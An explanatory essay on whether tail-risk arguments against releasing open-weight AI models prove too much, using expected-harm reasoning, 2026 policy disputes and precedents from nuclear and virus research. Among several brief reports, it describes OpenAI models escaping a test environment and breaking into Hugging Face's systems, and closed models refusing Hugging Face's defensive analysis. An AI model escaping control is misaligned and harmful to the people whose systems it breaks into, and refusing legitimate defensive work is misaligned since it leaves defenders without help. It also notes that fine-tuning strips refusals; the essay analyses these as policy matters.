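# The charge that tail-risk arguments against open AI release prove too much

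## Open release and the tail-risk argument against it

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to those models. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish weights on the internet. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model, and publishing the weights is called an open release.

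Researchers, companies and officials disagree about whether developers should keep releasing models openly as the models improve. Some fear that someone will use a published model to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Even an unlikely catastrophe can justify concern if the loss would be large enough. Critics reply that the same reasoning would condemn search engines. Whether they are right depends on the version of the argument, and both supporters and critics have addressed versions of very different strength.

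Open source requires releasing a model's training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference between open weights and open source matters little for catastrophic risk, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

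### What publication changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that separate open-weight models from closed ones: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model on one's own hardware, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. The case against open release relies mostly on easier customisation and the last two properties.

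Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, training it further on data they choose, to remove the refusals or add skills that the developer left out. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this when they wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

The developer also does not see what users do, because a model on a private machine sends nothing back. Companies that host open-weight models for others are a partial exception. They know which models they run and could cooperate with developers on some monitoring, but an attacker can avoid them.

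Finally, the developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can pass to one another directly. Meta tried to limit who received its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the restrictions failed. Seger and colleagues also point out that users need not install a safer version if the developer releases one, and those with harmful plans have a reason not to.

These properties also produce the benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can keep studying the same model because no vendor can retire it. Small firms avoid the cost of training, which for the Llama 2 series came to about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models are not necessarily safe, because users can sometimes fine-tune away their safeguards too if the developer sells fine-tuning. A closed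 developer can still cut off a user's access, however.

### The calculation

A tail risk is an improbable harm so large that it may account for most of the total expected harm. Expected harm is a harm's probability multiplied by its size, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths counts as five expected deaths.

Only the harm that a release adds should count against it. The baseline is what an attacker could use without the release, such as the web, textbooks, earlier open-weight models or a paid account with a closed one. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task over that baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that the release adds for society as a whole. A model may give a novice considerable uplift on one step of a plan but add almost no marginal risk, because the novice still fails at another step or existing defences catch the attempt.

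A simple rule for decisions follows. A release is unjustified when

Δp × L > B

where Δp is the probability of catastrophe with the release minus the probability without it, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B is the benefit of the release, net of its ordinary harms and in the same units as L.

If, for illustration, L is 10 million deaths and B is worth 20 lives saved, the break-even Δp is 1 in 500,000. At a Δp of 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 100 deaths and the release fails. At 1 in 10 million, it is one death and the release passes. There are too few past AI-assisted catastrophes to estimate Δp to within a factor of 100, so two careful analysts could reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. If publication helps defenders more than attackers, it makes the catastrophe less likely, so Δp is negative and the tail risk becomes a reason to publish.

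### Three strengths of the argument

The possibility version is the strongest in what it forbids:

1. Someone could use the published weights of model M to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen.
2. Nobody can withdraw the weights after publication.
3. No benefit justifies adding any chance of catastrophe, however small.
4. Therefore nobody should publish the weights of M.

Premise 1 is almost impossible to refute for a capable model, because it requires only that Δp be above zero. Whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 3, which either leaves B out of the calculation or treats L as infinite.

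The expected-harm version puts the numbers back:

1. Publishing the weights of M raises the probability of a catastrophe of size L by Δp over the baseline.
2. Δp × L is greater than B.
3. Nobody should make a release whose expected harm exceeds its benefit.
4. Therefore nobody should publish the weights of M.

The dispute here is over premise 2, and it concerns B as much as Δp. If a developer could deliver most of the benefit in a safer way, for instance by giving vetted researchers deep access to a closed model, then B is only the extra benefit of open release. The smaller B is, the smaller the Δp needed to rule out the release.

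The threshold version replaces the case-by-case estimate with a test:

1. An open-weight model with a stated capability C, such as the ability to take a non-expert most of the way to a biological weapon, would raise the probability of catastrophe unacceptably over the baseline.
2. Tests find that M has C, or would have it after changes that a competent user could make.
3. No safeguard would keep C from people who hold the weights.
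4. Therefore nobody should publish the weights of M until the baseline or society's defences have changed.

This version still requires an estimate when choosing C. If someone sets C so low that any useful model has it, this version becomes the same as the possibility version. The practical advantage of using a capability is that a developer can test for it before release, whereas nobody can observe a probability of 1 in 500,000.

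### The marginal-risk framework

Both the expected-harm and the threshold version depend on evidence about marginal risk, and in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step framework for providing it. An analyst identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The analyst next presents evidence that open-weight models add to that risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond to the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The choice of comparison matters throughout, because a release may add much to what web search offers but little to what a closed model with weak safeguards offers.

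The group applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing and disinformation to biological attack. Six of the seven were incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. The group stressed that these six did not on their own show an increase in risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. Open-weight models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so could the internet. Two studies from early 2024 had found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access in finding such information, and information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack.

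Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had owned such tools for years, defenders used them too, and the group knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop, and victims had already come forward.

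So the framework can count against open release, as it clearly did where harm from open-weight models was frequent and visible. It is less useful for tail risks, because one would expect years without a catastrophe whether Δp is zero or merely small. The group acknowledged other limits. The framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and the paper sets aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves seize control. The framework helps to estimate Δp for known threats, but not the rest of the inequality.

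Its findings also date from February 2024. The low rating for automated flaw-finding depended on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its closed model Mythos was adept at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Mozilla puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, open-weight models will match this skill within months of closed ones. Defenders can use that interval, but the 2024 assumption no longer looks safe.

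### Who argues what

Seger and colleagues gave the expected-harm version of the argument its best-known early statement. They wrote that for some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future", the risks of significant physical harm and disruption to key functions of society might outweigh the benefits of open release, and that developers should then not release the weights, "at least not initially". But they judged that open release of software and AI had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks.

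They expected a change because AI models differ from ordinary software. Openness in ordinary software has tended to help defenders more than attackers, since many people find and fix flaws. With AI models, they argued, an attacker can strip out the safeguards and study the model for weaknesses, while fixing a flaw takes long research and the fix may never reach copies already in use. This argument gives grounds for thinking that Δp rises with capability, but it does not establish the point at which Δp × L exceeds B. Their recommendations lean towards the threshold version. They recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, and that the tests cover what others could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

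Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds something close to the threshold version. In July 2026 he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the danger lay in models that could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. That is a reason to reject the possibility version for AI in general, but it applies less well to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

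Neither Amodei nor Seger and colleagues defend the possibility version, so criticism of it does not address their positions. A tail-risk argument can still slide towards that version when nobody supplies an estimate or a test.

### The dispute in 2026

The question became urgent for governments in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials considered restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies also signed. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, though Anthropic was not one of them.

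The signatories accept the tail-risk argument's factual premises that developers cannot control weights once they publish them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they deny that prohibition follows. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those of the attackers, that many independent examiners find more flaws than a few companies do, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In terms of the inequality, they hold that B is large and suggest that Δp may be negative.

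Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, which doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second was misuse, where he wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But banning American businesses from using these models would achieve nothing, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The tail-risk argument therefore bears on the decision to publish, but gives little support to rules about who may use a model afterward, because they leave Δp almost unchanged.

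The two sides therefore disagree about less than the headlines suggested. Amodei doubted that giving everyone access necessarily favours defenders, with biology as his main counterexample. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and argued that whether open-weight models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for frequent harms, but for a tail risk it could mean waiting for the catastrophe, unless a worrying test result counts as a demonstration.

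The dispute has included accusations of commercial motives. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Chip makers such as Nvidia, meanwhile, profit from every additional model. But the companies' positions don't always match their commercial interests, since Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models and signed anyway.

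An incident from the same month was useful to both sides. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff turned to open-weight models they could run themselves. The break-in is evidence that models can now do serious damage, but not evidence about open release, because the attacking models were OpenAI's own and ran under its control. The refusals are direct evidence for one of the benefits in B, the value to defenders of a model that no vendor can switch off.

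The US government has so far not restricted the publication of open-weight models. On 4 August officials told AI companies that a new voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release would not cover them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped, which would amount to a loose threshold. Other federal measures had different aims. If Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026) is accurate, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products because of the danger to government data, in an order signed on 24 July and published in October. A November rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), dealt with remote access to advanced chips. Later that month officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose their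 use of Chinese models, to discourage dependence on them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They had not restricted the Chinese developers themselves.

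## What it means to say the argument proves too much

Critics can attack the tail-risk argument without estimating any probabilities. They keep its premises but replace "open-weight model" with something everyone accepts, called the parallel case, and see whether an absurd conclusion follows. If it does, the argument proves too much, and at least one of its premises must be false.

A biology textbook shows how the swap works on the possibility version:

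1. Someone could use textbook T to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen.
2. Nobody can withdraw the copies after publication.
3. No benefit justifies adding any chance of catastrophe, however small.
4. Therefore nobody should publish T.

Almost everyone rejects this conclusion, so they must reject one of the premises. Premise 1 is as hard to refute for a textbook as for a model, and premise 2 is true of any printed book. That leaves premise 3, which mentions neither books nor models, so anyone who rejects it for the textbook has also rejected it for the model.

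Replacing the model with a textbook is decisive against the original argument only if both arguments share the faulty premise. If the faulty premise were instead that the textbook raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, the same claim about a model could still be true.

A defender of the tail-risk argument can respond in three ways. The first is to name a difference between the model and the textbook and explain why it matters. The second is to accept the conclusion and agree that the textbook should stay unpublished. Governments and journals have sometimes limited what scientists publish, so this position has precedent, though few would extend it to search engines. The third is to weaken the premises until they no longer rule out publishing the textbook, then check whether they still rule out releasing the model.

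### Web search in 2020

The fullest statement of the charge is *Propaganda or Science*, which the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted on an internet forum in November 2023. It followed every citation on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' case against releasing some highly capable models. The experiment that such papers cited most often had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. The best evidence came from Anthropic's public statements, which rested on data that outsiders could not see. 1a3orn called this "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy.

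The essay sets out two principles that any such case should meet. The substitution principle requires evidence that models can or will provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder doesn't make anyone safer if an encyclopedia explains it too. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

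1a3orn then considers a study of whether open-weight models would give people access to pandemic agents. The researchers granted that the information was available elsewhere, but claimed that language models, especially future ones, make it quicker to understand and so affect what people attempt. 1a3orn imagines a world where web search arrives only in 2020 and researchers worried about biotechnology publish the paragraph making this claim, with "Google search" in place of the language models and print journals in place of web pages. The paragraph sounds just as plausible, since search also simplifies information and saves people from going through many sources. But most people would not conclude that governments should outlaw search engines.

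The example shows that easier access alone cannot justify a ban. Some of its force comes from hindsight, though, because readers now know that web search has existed for 25 years without an obvious catastrophe. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, since a constant risk of 11% a year would still produce 25 clean years about one time in 20. Confidence in search engines must come mostly from their enormous benefits and from the belief, an application of the blocker principle, that information was never the main obstacle to causing harm.

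The study proposed liability for catastrophes, backed by compulsory insurance, rather than a ban, as one of its researchers pointed out in the discussion below the essay. 1a3orn replied that if the US government had demanded such insurance from everyone who released open-source software in 1995, almost nobody would have released any, so the proposal amounts to a ban. An insurer able to price the risk would have charged most of those programmers very little. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and a tail risk may have none, so the objection is stronger for AI models than for the software of 1995.

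### Paper, groceries and pens

Another participant in that discussion, a supporter of open source, thought that claiming AI cannot help anyone make a biological weapon was a losing argument, because AI helps with more and more tasks and this one is unlikely to be an exception. But the participant argued that paper, computers and electric light help too, and nobody would ban paper because a weapons laboratory keeps its notes on it. Evidence that AI is more useful for making weapons than for doing things in general would change this person's mind.

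That demand is fair for the possibility version but too strict for the others. A model could help medicine and weapons equally and still do more harm than good, if a single successful attack would kill millions. Someone in the same discussion replied that it is better to compare attackers with defenders, which is closer to what the inequality Δp × L > B requires.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments should have to show strong proof of harm before limiting AI, just as they would before limiting free speech, the web, the power supply or the sale of groceries. It holds that powerful open-weight models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would address it. The article concedes that open-weight models are easier to misuse than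 equivalent closed ones.

It also proposes that confidence in an estimate should count alongside the probability and size of the harm. Including confidence in the calculation risks counting the same doubt twice. If an analyst thinks Δp is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or zero, the inequality should use 1 in 2,000, which already accounts for the doubt. The proposal makes more sense as protection against inflated estimates, which are easy to produce when nobody can check them.

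The parallels also don't support releasing models without any rules. Electricity is legal everywhere, but suppliers and electricians follow extensive safety rules. AI Frontiers itself would accept compulsory outside testing before release, plus a documented decision that weighs the known risks, comparing these duties to those in healthcare, transport and nuclear power. Using nuclear power as the parallel instead of groceries would make much stricter rules look normal, so anyone who uses a parallel has to explain why it is the closest one.

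Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, makes the broadest case for openness. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and possibly license their developers. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so requiring models to be safe ends up preventing anyone outside a few companies from having the full model. He would regulate what people do with models, as the law does with pen and paper, and would not hold the maker of a general tool responsible for its misuse. He would also protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories directly, which he considers a smaller job than policing the world's computers.

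Howard's principle fits ordinary misuse well, but it can also prove too much. Applied to every general-purpose product, it would rule out precautions that most people accept. For example, fertiliser has many ordinary uses, but some sellers control who gets it because some buyers want to make explosives. Liability after the event also works poorly against an attacker who expects to die, and no court could compensate for the loss of millions of lives.

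His more damaging point is, in effect, a tail-risk argument against keeping models closed. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, the companies and governments with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Others will try to steal the weights or spend the money to train their own models (he put the cost at about $100 million in 2023). The resulting concentration of power could destroy society and may be impossible to undo.

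Applied to model weights, the possibility version has a worse problem than its absurd conclusion about textbooks. Publishing the weights adds some chance of catastrophe through misuse, and withholding them adds some chance of catastrophe through concentrated power. If no benefit can justify adding any chance of catastrophe, both are forbidden. Only comparing the two probabilities can settle the matter, and the possibility version rules out that comparison.

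### The swap on the stronger versions

The expected-harm version still works when textbooks replace models, because most people can comfortably apply its general premise to textbooks too. That premise is that nobody should make a release whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. It can give different verdicts on a textbook and a model, neither of them absurd, because the numbers differ. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If a textbook raises its yearly probability by 1 in 100 million, the expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year, and the benefit of training doctors easily outweighs that. If a model raises the probability by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year, and its open release would need very large benefits to be justified.

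A simple model shows how such different figures can arise. Suppose n groups a year attempt an attack. Each group obtains the necessary knowledge with probability k and clears all the other hurdles, such as getting materials and equipment, with probability m. As long as the product is small, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about n × k × m. If a release raises k from k₀ to k₁, then

Δp ≈ n × m × (k₁ − k₀)

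The substitution principle concerns k₁ − k₀, the knowledge that the model adds to what books and search engines already give. The blocker principle concerns m. Suppose ten groups try each year, and the model raises each group's chance of having the knowledge from 1% to certainty. If m is 1 in 10,000, then Δp is about 1 in 1,000. If m is 1 in a billion, Δp is about 1 in 100 million. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that a dispute about blockers can change Δp by a factor of 100,000.

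The model also shows a weakness in the essay's treatment of blockers. 1a3orn argues that if other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty and knowledge only 0.1%, a language model adds only marginally to the danger. That holds if difficulty means time or effort. But if the steps are separate hurdles, removing a minor one can still multiply the chance of success. In the example with m at 1 in 10,000, knowledge is the much lower hurdle, yet removing it makes an attack 100 times more likely.

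Web search fits the same formula. If it raised k from 0.5% to 1%, with ten groups a year and m at 1 in 10,000, it would add 5 in a million to the yearly probability, or 50 expected deaths a year. Almost anyone would accept that in exchange for web search. So a person can consistently believe that search engines carry a real tail risk, approve of them, and oppose the release of a particular model.

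Greater model capability may also raise both sides of the inequality. 1a3orn noted that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argued that even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open models sped up cures for several cancers. Critics in the essay's comments replied that the fear is of a disease that spreads, as COVID-19 did, which anthrax does not. They added that a model good enough to speed up cancer research would probably be good enough to help with weapons. A defender of release therefore cannot assume great capability when estimating the benefit B and little capability when estimating the added risk Δp. Likewise, an opponent who assumes that a model could make a novice dangerous should also expect it to be very useful to doctors.

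With the threshold version, the result of the swap depends on how capability C is defined. If C means making technical information easier to find and understand, search engines have it, and the imagined 2020 paper condemns them. If C means taking a non-expert most of the way to a biological weapon, neither search engines nor textbooks have it, because they don't correct a reader's mistakes. The parallel case is a useful check on C, because a test that a search engine would fail is too strict.

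University teaching is a harder parallel for this version of the argument. A biology degree provides knowledge, practical training and access to equipment, yet no one proposes closing biology departments. A defender would have to deny the parallel on the grounds that degrees take years, places are limited, and teachers know their students, whereas a published model is available to anyone at once. Those differences are real, but whether they are large enough depends on evidence and can't be settled by the logical form of the charge.

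### Which models the argument is about

Supporters of the tail-risk argument often reply that critics describe today's models, while the argument concerns future ones. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay complained that critics make the worry look ridiculous by presenting it as fear of a chatbot that tells people what they could find in a library. The commenter wrote that nobody serious was claiming that current systems posed the danger. Seger and colleagues had made the same point in a footnote to their policy paper. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction.

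The critic 1a3orn replied that the policy paper's factual claims concerned models that might be indefinitely far in the future, while its recommendations were for governments and developers to follow now or soon. Another participant could not tell which future systems the safety researchers would ever allow to be open, and thought this uncertainty explained much of the resistance. Not every proponent limited their claims to future models. The same participant said that one researcher on the pandemic-agent study had just claimed that the release of Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, had harmed everyone on Earth.

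A supporter responded that ignorance about which systems would be safe is a reason to do more work before an irreversible release, not an argument for openness. That is reasonable, but no evidence can refute an argument about unspecified future models, because after each harmless release its proponents can say the danger lies in the next model. Referring to future models also doesn't distinguish AI from the parallel case, since the imagined paper about web search could make the same argument about future search engines. Proponents can meet the objection by naming a capability, as the threshold version requires.

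*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* was written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The main concern was biological weapons. The essay estimates that open-weight models with this ability would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year and kill perhaps 100,000 people a year in expectation. It puts deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million, and 0.1% of that is 30,000, so the rest of the estimate must come from a higher probability or from worse pandemics. The essay calls the figure very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists exist.

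An estimated 100,000 deaths a year, valued at $1 million to $10 million per life, amounts to $100 billion to $1 trillion in annual damage, and the author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. The author still judges that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights for safety work and more people would become aware of AI. Both effects might reduce the chance, roughly 30% in the author's view, that AI systems take control from humans. The estimated deaths therefore don't settle the case against release, even for someone who takes them seriously, because release might also reduce a tail risk. The author declines to campaign for such releases and expects the balance to turn against them once models can greatly speed up AI research or work on new biological weapons.

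### Anthropic's objection to the June 2026 order

Anthropic supports restrictions on some open-weight models, but in June 2026 it used the same form of argument against a restriction on itself. It had just launched Fable 5, a public model related to its more restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched off both models for all customers.

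Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This is the substitution principle applied to a closed model. The company then argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The parallel cases here are the other companies' models, and the disputed premise is that any known way round a safeguard justifies a recall.

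Anthropic accepted some restrictions in its statement, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This answers the charge by weakening the argument's premises, and it came from the company being restricted. Outsiders could do little to check the company's factual claims, because the government had not published its evidence and the company had an obvious interest in the outcome.

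The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. It was unclear what the company had changed in the models, so the reversal doesn't show that officials accepted the argument.

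When Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter in July, The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* pointed out that the company had used the letter's reasoning for itself six weeks earlier. The argument both times was that a restriction takes a capability away from people who follow the rules without removing it from the world. But the article also noted that the cases differed, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled and had not asked to publish the weights.

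Only part of the June argument carries over to open release. Anthropic's defence was partly that it monitored Fable 5, kept customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and could shut attacks down. By complying with the order, it also showed that it could withdraw the model within hours. A developer that has published weights has none of these controls over the copies. The claim that the capability was widely available applies only partly, because GPT-5.5 is also a closed model whose developer can monitor users and cut them off. The relevant baseline for publishing weights includes what attackers can already get from such models despite their safeguards, and what earlier open-weight models can do without safeguards.

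## How dangerous scientific publications have been handled

The comparison with scientific publication helps critics less than the one with web search, because restricting publication is not obviously absurd. Judges, officials and journal editors have several times considered stopping a particular publication, and have sometimes tried to.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. He worked out the design over six months from public sources, interviews and permitted visits to weapons plants. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and that the public could debate nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy went to court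 after they sent it a draft for comment.

American courts presume strongly against stopping a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, and in March 1979 the federal judge Robert Warren barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb.

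Warren (1979) gave reasons for his order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that resemble the tail-risk argument. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but that people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren called this a "disparity of risk" and put no probability on the annihilation. On its own, that reasoning is close to the possibility version of the argument and could have justified suppressing much ordinary physics.

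However, Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, testified to the same effect. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He saw no plausible reason why public debate needed the technical details. In terms of the inequality, he judged that Δp was above zero, L was enormous and B was small.

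The defence replied that the information was already public. One physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article. Warren answered that it takes skill to recognise the relevant facts and put them together, so an assembled account can be more dangerous than its scattered sources. His point matters for AI models, which are good at assembling scattered information, but on its own it would also rule out publishing any good textbook.

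The order held for about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. Other scientists complained that the government's court filings had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from an amateur, Chuck Hansen, describing a design he had worked out himself. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

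This outcome supports the critics, since a court order could not contain what several outsiders could work out, and the attempt revealed more. But the court also restricted one article under a law that leaves physics textbooks alone. The lack of an obvious disaster afterwards is weak evidence for either side's general claim. Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and two more have since claimed to have tested one, India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017. Such slow spread would be expected if factories and materials were the main obstacle, as Warren himself thought.

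### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people. In October 2005 American government scientists and their colleagues published the last parts of the virus's genetic sequence in *Nature*, and a companion paper in *Science* reported that researchers had reconstructed the virus and studied it in animals. The danger was that someone might repeat the work and release the virus, deliberately or by accident.

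Health officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel of outside experts, to review the papers shortly before publication. The board supported publishing them because it judged that the scientific benefits outweighed the risk of misuse, and the journals printed them in full. The government restricted the physical virus instead, adding the reconstructed strain within weeks to the list of agents that only registered laboratories may hold.

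The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy attacked the decision in the *New York Times* that month. They compared the genome to a weapon design and wanted access limited to scientists who could show they would keep it secure. The board's defenders can point to later research, such as a 2010 report that the vaccine against the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice from the reconstructed virus, which suggests that Δp for this virus has fallen. The two decades without misuse are weaker evidence, for the same reason that web search's clean record is. The case mostly helps the critics, because a panel set up to assess such risks reviewed the genome of one of history's deadliest viruses and supported publishing it.

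### The bird flu papers

Six years later the same board reached the opposite conclusion, then changed its mind. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

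In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised two journals to publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 bird flu studies but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would give the full details only to selected scientists. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the board's chair, Paul Keim, told a reporter that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous". The board could not compel anyone, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that both journals held the papers back. The board's reasons included the risk of accidental release as well as bioterrorism.

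On 30 March 2012 the NSABB reversed itself after a two-day meeting on revised manuscripts. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records unanimous support for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. One reason was new evidence that knowing the mutations could help public health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature, though CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* notes that the board did not elaborate. Fouchier had also made clear that the altered virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air.

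The verdict changed as the estimated benefit rose and the estimated harm fell, which is how the expected-harm version of the argument should work. The 12–6 split also shows that experts can disagree widely after reading the same manuscript.

NIH accepted the advice in April, but the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). He got a licence, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

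Supporters of restriction can cite this case as one in which respected scientists favored redacting two papers, leading journals delayed publication for months on nonbinding advice, and a democratic government treated a manuscript as a controlled export. Critics can reply that neither paper was redacted in the end.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had recreated horsepox, a virus apparently extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared the paper would help someone bring smallpox back. The researchers wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and scientists had already recreated a much smaller virus, polio, in 2002.

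The journal had to decide whether to publish, and its committee on dual-use research (research that could serve harmful as well as useful ends) judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The main result was already public by then, because Evans had described it to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and the press had reported it in 2017. The journal's decision could therefore affect only the added risk from publishing the details.

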